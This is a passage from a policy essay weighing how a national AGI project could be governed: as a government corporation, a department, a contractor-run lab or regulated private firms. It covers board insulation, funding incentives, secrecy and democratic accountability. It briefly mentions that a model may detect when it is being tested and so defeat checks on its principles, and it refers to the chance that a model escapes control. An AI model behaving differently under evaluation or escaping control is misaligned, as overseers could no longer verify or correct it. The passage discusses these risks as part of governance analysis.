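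Under the wealth fund bill, Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or about $21 billion from OpenAI alone. These payments must not require the sale of shares, so much of the cash would have to come from dividends. Members of Congress would then have a reason to want the companies to grow quickly and to dislike a costly pause. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* warns that a government shareholder would have perverse incentives and might protect established companies. The same worry applies to a corporation the government owns outright.

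An AGI corporation might also need few people to carry out an order. The Postal Service has more than half a million employees, and a President who wanted to hold back ballots would need many of them to cooperate. Bostrom points out that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda and policing, which would make a coup easier. Officials who refused to take part could then do little to stop it.

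Forethought proposes that the written principles used to train the AI prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. The draft charter could include this rule and require five directors to approve any change. But nobody can yet verify with confidence that a model follows such a principle, especially if the model can detect when it is being tested.

A secret AGI project may have no customers outside the government to notice poor performance, as customers of the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Postal Service notice expensive electricity and late post. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was Vice President. Secrecy weakens several checks at once, because voters, courts and most of Congress cannot act on a project they do not know about.

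### A department, a contractor or regulated companies

Instead of creating a corporation, Congress could give the work to a department or hire a contractor to run a government laboratory. It could also leave development to private companies and regulate them.

| Form | Who can dismiss the leaders | Who controls the money | Who checks safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | President | Congress, usually each year | Inspector general, GAO |
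| Contractor-run laboratory | Contractor's board | The agency that pays it | The agency and any outside safety board |
| Regulated private companies | Company boards and shareholders | Investors and customers | Regulator, outside evaluators |
| Corporation under the draft charter | President | Congress, in stages | Separate regulator on site, GAO |

A department would be the simplest choice, as the Genesis Mission shows, and voters would know that the President was responsible for it. But government pay and purchasing rules would make it hard to compete for engineers and chips. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, complains that government-minded papers on AI often rely on ideas six months out of date. His criticism is of papers rather than departments, but a department that took six months to approve a purchase would have a similar problem. After *Slaughter*, a corporation's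 directors have little more protection from the President than a department's officials do. The corporation's main remaining advantages are its flexible finances and the special voting rules that Congress can write into its charter.

At Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, the government owns the laboratory and an outside contractor employs the staff. Such a contractor can pay higher salaries than a government department. Its executives are not federal officers, so the President cannot dismiss them directly, although the government can end the contract. Outside checks on the weapons plants are weak. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Energy Department must respond to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's recommendations but may reject them. The contractor may also become impossible to replace. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government with only one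 capable AI supplier has no leverage over it.

Regulating private companies would avoid that problem as long as several remained competitive. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening CAISI as the main federal body for AI safety. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, as summarised by Representative Lori Trahan's office, would establish CAISI by law within the Commerce Department and provide for independent organisations to verify companies' safety work. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control altogether and observes that every major technology has prompted similar demands.

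Bostrom argues that the government does not need to own a company to control it. The government is the main customer of defence companies, decides who gets security clearances, places its own staff in their factories and can force them to put its orders first. He also thinks private ownership would be fairer to the rest of the world. On a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts inequality in global share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96.

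The comparison is less useful than it looks because it measures who would share the profits, while the greatest danger may come from whoever commands the system. A small shareholder in another country would have almost no say in who commands it. Separating the company from its regulator is still an advantage, because a government that owns the developer has to regulate itself, and public power plants break air pollution rules slightly more often than private ones.

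Competition is the main weakness of private development. A company that pauses for safety may lose customers to one that does not. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single national project could pause without worrying about American rivals, though it would still have foreign ones. This is the best argument for a government corporation, but it works only if Congress also stops private companies from building AGI, because otherwise the corporation would be one more competitor.

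### The objection from democracy

Even a well-designed board might protect the wrong people. Its unelected directors would make decisions affecting every American's job and safety, and they would probably come from a small group of experts who know one another and share assumptions about risk. If voters elected a President who had promised to release the corporation's technology cheaply, or to stop developing it, the board might refuse for years. Joe Biden could not dismiss Louis DeJoy as postmaster general in 2021, and a board in charge of AGI could do more damage than the leaders of the Postal Service.

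Chief Justice Roberts raised the same concern about voters in *Slaughter*, and some supporters of public ownership share it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, favour government stakes in companies because they think the public should have a say in how AI changes work and public life. They criticise the Trump administration for acquiring its stakes with almost no public debate, but an insulated corporation could exclude the public just as much.

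Defenders of an insulated board can reply that elections come only every two or four years, and that a President who controlled AGI might use it to win the next one. A rule that protects the board from one powerful person may also protect the voters. The board's independence can also be narrow, as in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, which would let it decide only whether a step is technically safe and leave diplomacy and military strategy to elected leaders and their officials. Under the draft charter, the President could always stop the work and Congress could refuse to fund it.

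This reply works better for clearly unlawful orders than for disputes about risk. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will escape control, but they have no special authority to decide whether a 1 percent chance is acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that no clear line separates safety from strategy. A board that can refuse any step also sets the pace of the project.

Congress could meet much of the objection by letting the elected branches overrule the board together. If the directors refused to approve a step, Congress could allow it through a joint resolution signed by the President. The board would first have to publish its reasons, leaving out only technical secrets. Members of Congress would then have to vote in public for a step the government's own experts had called unsafe. A party that held the White House and both houses might still overrule the board within days.
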